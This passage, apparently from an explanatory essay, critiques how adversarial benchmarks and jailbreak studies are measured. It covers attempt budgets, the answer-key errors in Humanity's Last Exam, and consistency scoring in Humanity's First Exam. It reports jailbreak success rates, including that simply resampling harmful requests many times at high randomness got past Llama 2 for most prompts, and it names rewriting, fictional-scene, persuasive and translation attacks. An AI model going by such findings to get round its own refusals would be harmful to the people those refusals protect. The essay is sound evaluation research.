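Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts an attack gets. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an existing attack. But they collected 392 replies per request for their method, eight under each of 49 settings, and selected the most promising one. They collected only one reply per request for the existing attack.

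If each reply has a probability p of being a success and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time. The two published figures therefore measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake of comparing them directly to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

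They then tested repetition alone by sending Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts unchanged to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested scored 88% on the same model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is little evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repetition. But a complicated attack needs to beat repetition before anyone can call it effective.

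Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led the fictional-scene attack by 32 points when it could use up to 25 replies and the fictional-scene attack could use only one. When each could use at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They had also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend equal budgets but note that equal numbers of replies can still involve very different amounts of computing.

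Automated attacks can still be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a single success can prove that a weakness exists, and that many red-teaming exercises aim only to do that. Beat the Machine described a search for such "unknown unknowns" in 2011. But counting attempts becomes essential when someone uses the results to rank attacks or models.

Humanity's Last Exam is a better example of reporting. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI asked experts to write questions at the edge of human knowledge, so people again wrote the questions and live models answered them. The prize fund was $500,000. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which the models failed on about 13,000, and published 2,500 questions.

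About 19% of attempts got past the models, almost the same as the unverified error rate of 18.5% over ANLI's three rounds, although an ANLI writer had only one model to fool at a time. It took about 28 attempts to produce each published question. Some of the 10,500 unpublished questions that got past the models may also have exposed genuine model failures, because reviewers were choosing the best questions as well as rejecting faulty ones. The prizes came to $200 per published question, not counting the reviewers' time, compared with about $1 per example for ANLI.

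### The answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues were less careful about confirming the answers. They had experts review the questions, but told them they didn't need to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes, which is often too short for questions at the frontier of a subject.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human review and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 and gave the answer as oganesson, a synthetic element that may not be a gas and of which physicists have made only a few atoms.

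Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, which put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Part of the difference from FutureHouse's estimate comes from how disagreement is counted. If one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's method, the rate on the health-related questions would rise from 18% to 25%. The true share of wrong answers is uncertain, but even 15.4% is large for an exam on which a few points separate leading models.

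Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the available experts could not settle them. Not all the corrected questions had wrong answers, since some had a fault only in the written explanation, which does not affect scores.

The next table shows percent accuracy on questions without images, before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions whose text or answer was corrected.

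| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Corrected part, original | Corrected part, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
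| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The table lets readers estimate what share of the scored questions were faulty. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the corrected part and 7.8 on the whole exam, so the corrected part must be about 7.8 / 29.9, or 26%, of the whole. The other models' gains imply between 24% and 29%.

The way the organisers chose questions helps explain why so many were faulty. If an expert supplies a wrong answer and the models all give the right one, the question appears to have stumped them and is accepted. Accurate models therefore make this filter more likely to reject valid questions and keep faulty ones. ANLI's checkers had guarded against this problem.

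The corrected scores may be slightly too high because Zhai and colleagues used several frontier models, with eight attempts at each question, to help find errors and check repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to notice answers that models tend to give. The corrections changed the scores but not the models' ranking, so the faulty answer key still identified the best model, though it was badly misleading about how much these models could not do.

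### Several models as the adversary

Humanity's Last Exam tried each question on up to six models. Using several models reduces the bias against any one of them, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer key, because capable models can all answer correctly and still be marked wrong.

For Google DeepMind's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead wrote simple questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it if any model got it wrong at least once.

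A question therefore had 20 chances to qualify. If every model answers a question correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Some questions may have been included because of one chance error. That suits an exam meant to measure how reliably models do easy things, but a question's inclusion is weak evidence that models have a lasting weakness.

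The panel was also uneven, with two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Of the 20 answers, eight came from Google's models, eight from Anthropic's and four from OpenAI's. Questions that exposed a weakness peculiar to OpenAI's models therefore had fewer chances to enter the exam. The effect is probably smaller than in ANLI's first round, which used a single BERT model, but it could matter when the leading models' scores are a point or two apart.

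Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak with the existing one on only one model, Llama 2 13B, which is where the figures of 89% and 31% come from. Results from one model can be a poor guide to others. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, persuasive rewording worked on 100% of requests to Vicuna, 36% to Qwen3-8B and 22% to Llama 2, as scored by the Qwen3 judge.

### New rounds and old tests

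Phan and colleagues planned a rolling version of Humanity's Last Exam, to which they would keep adding questions. They cite Dynabench, which makes this the clearest case of a later project borrowing the idea of a changing benchmark. However, the first four tasks on Dynabench had shown that planning a round does not guarantee completing it.

Google DeepMind invited the public to find further failures. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the exam together with a contest on Kaggle, Google's website for data science competitions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the contest runs for three weeks and offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail. People are again earning money by fooling a model, as they did 15 years earlier in Beat the Machine. The contest could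 supply a second round of questions, which would need the same checks as the first.

Jailbreak researchers have often reused the same requests. In a paper from October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, which dates from 2023, as do two of their three target models. This was reasonable for a study of how to measure attacks, because it let them compare methods under conditions other researchers had used. But success rates on such a list are weak evidence of how current models would respond to new requests.

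Several of the automated attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested work in rounds of a kind, revising a request in response to the target's replies, and one runs for 250 steps. But the target never changes. In the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, data collected against a fixed target was less useful for training than data collected against an updated one. Unlike these attacks, AdaTest let its users retrain the target and test it again.

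Keeping old tests is also useful when they turn out to contain errors. Zhai and colleagues ran every model on both the original and corrected versions of Humanity's Last Exam, so readers can distinguish a model's improvement from the effect of correcting the answer key. They also kept the 689 uncertain questions, each with a note on why it was uncertain and what kind of expert might resolve it.

### Planned skills and close variants

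For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues planned what to cover before they wrote the questions. They collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit that showed models making elementary mistakes, and sorted them into five broad areas. Many questions in a trial set of 500 prompts tested several skills at once, so they divided the areas into 23 narrower skills. Each new question had to test only one skill so that a wrong answer would point to a particular weakness.

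Kelly and colleagues' list for Humanity's First Exam looks much like the rows of CheckList's grid. But Ribeiro and colleagues had started from linguistic abilities that a model ought to have, while Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had already noticed and found worth sharing. Their list is therefore less likely to include a weakness that nobody posts about.

Requiring each question to cause a failure also worked against the plan, because a skill that every model on the panel has mastered can supply no questions, however important it is. In all, 321 questions passed the tests for entry, and the finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four. It covers 20 of the 23 skills, but unevenly. Thirteen groups test whether models follow strict instructions, two test cause and effect, and none test analogies. The two groups on cause and effect contain only eight prompts, too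 few to show how well a model understands it.

Each group consists of close variants of one question that had passed the entry tests. The best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once in four attempts and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

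Part of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97^4). The consistency score is useful because it reflects what someone who relies on a model every day will experience, but a lower score does not by itself show a new kind of weakness.

The measure resembles the consistency score that Gardner and colleagues used for contrast sets in 2020, but Kelly and colleagues credit a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues. Kelly's team notes that earlier tests measured either repeated tries or close variants, and says it knows of none that combined the two for simple questions in text and images.

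A question also had to have "shock value" to be included in the exam, meaning that failure would look absurd in so capable a model. This is a good way to find memorable examples, but it makes the exam less representative of everyday use, so a model's error rate on the exam does not show how often it will fail on ordinary requests.

Humanity's Last Exam had no comparable balance between subjects. Its coverage depended largely on what experts chose to submit and what the models could not answer. About 41% of the questions are in mathematics and 4% in engineering, so a model's average score is to a large extent a mathematics score.

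### Ordinary inputs beside adversarial ones

*Beat the AI* and the randomised trial had shown that results on adversarial questions poorly predict results on ordinary ones. In 2026, *AgentPerturb* paired altered tasks with their originals, so that a low score on an altered task can be told apart from an inability to do the task at all.

Neither of the two exams offers this comparison. Humanity's Last Exam contains only questions that the models had answered incorrectly, so a score of 40% does not mean that a model can answer 40% of hard expert questions. By the organisers' count, more than 80% of attempts to write such questions failed. Keeping a random sample of the rejected questions would have taken little effort, apart from checking the answers, and would have shown how much of the exam's difficulty came from the filter.

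In jailbreak research, one of the two relevant kinds of ordinary input is the same harmful request without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues included this comparison. According to the Qwen3 judge, Vicuna gave harmful help for 24% of the plain requests and only 6% of the translated ones, even though the translation attack had four attempts at each request.

The other is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. When Röttger and colleagues tried HateCheck's harmless cases on four models, three wrongly flagged more than half. The 50 requests in Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment are all harmful, as their question required. But Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies treat safety as the refusal of harmful requests. By that standard, a model that refuses every request counts as perfectly safe, and attack success rates alone can't distinguish it from one that refuses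 only the harmful ones.

### Where the cost of cheap questions went

Before automation, the main expense was paying people to write examples, including the many attempts that failed. A language model makes both the writing and the failed attempts cheap, but people still have to check the examples. As early as 2022, Liu and colleagues spent almost all of the money for *WANLI* on reviewers.

Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, make the same argument about tests for robots and other systems that act in real or simulated surroundings. They conclude that automation often shifts the effort a benchmark requires to validation, auditing and upkeep instead of removing it. They cite Dynabench among earlier work that argued evaluation needs rules for maintenance as well as more data.

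Their conclusion is plausible, but they compare costs only in words, because most benchmark papers do not report budgets, working hours or computing time in comparable form. ANLI and *Beat the AI* at least partly followed the advice to report what each confirmed failure cost, but later work seems to have ignored this advice more often than any other. Without those figures, nobody can say whether automated testing is cheaper per confirmed failure or only per generated question.

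Checking questions can take a lot of work. The two raters for BenchBench read 150 items, and reading all 14,893 would have taken about a hundred times as much work. For Humanity's Last Exam, reading each of the 13,000 questions that stumped the models once, at five minutes per question, would take nearly 1,100 hours. Limiting the time per question kept the work down in 2025. A year later, Zhai and colleagues had two independent teams of experts propose repairs to the faulty questions and a third group decide between them, but more than a quarter of the exam was still unresolved when they finished.
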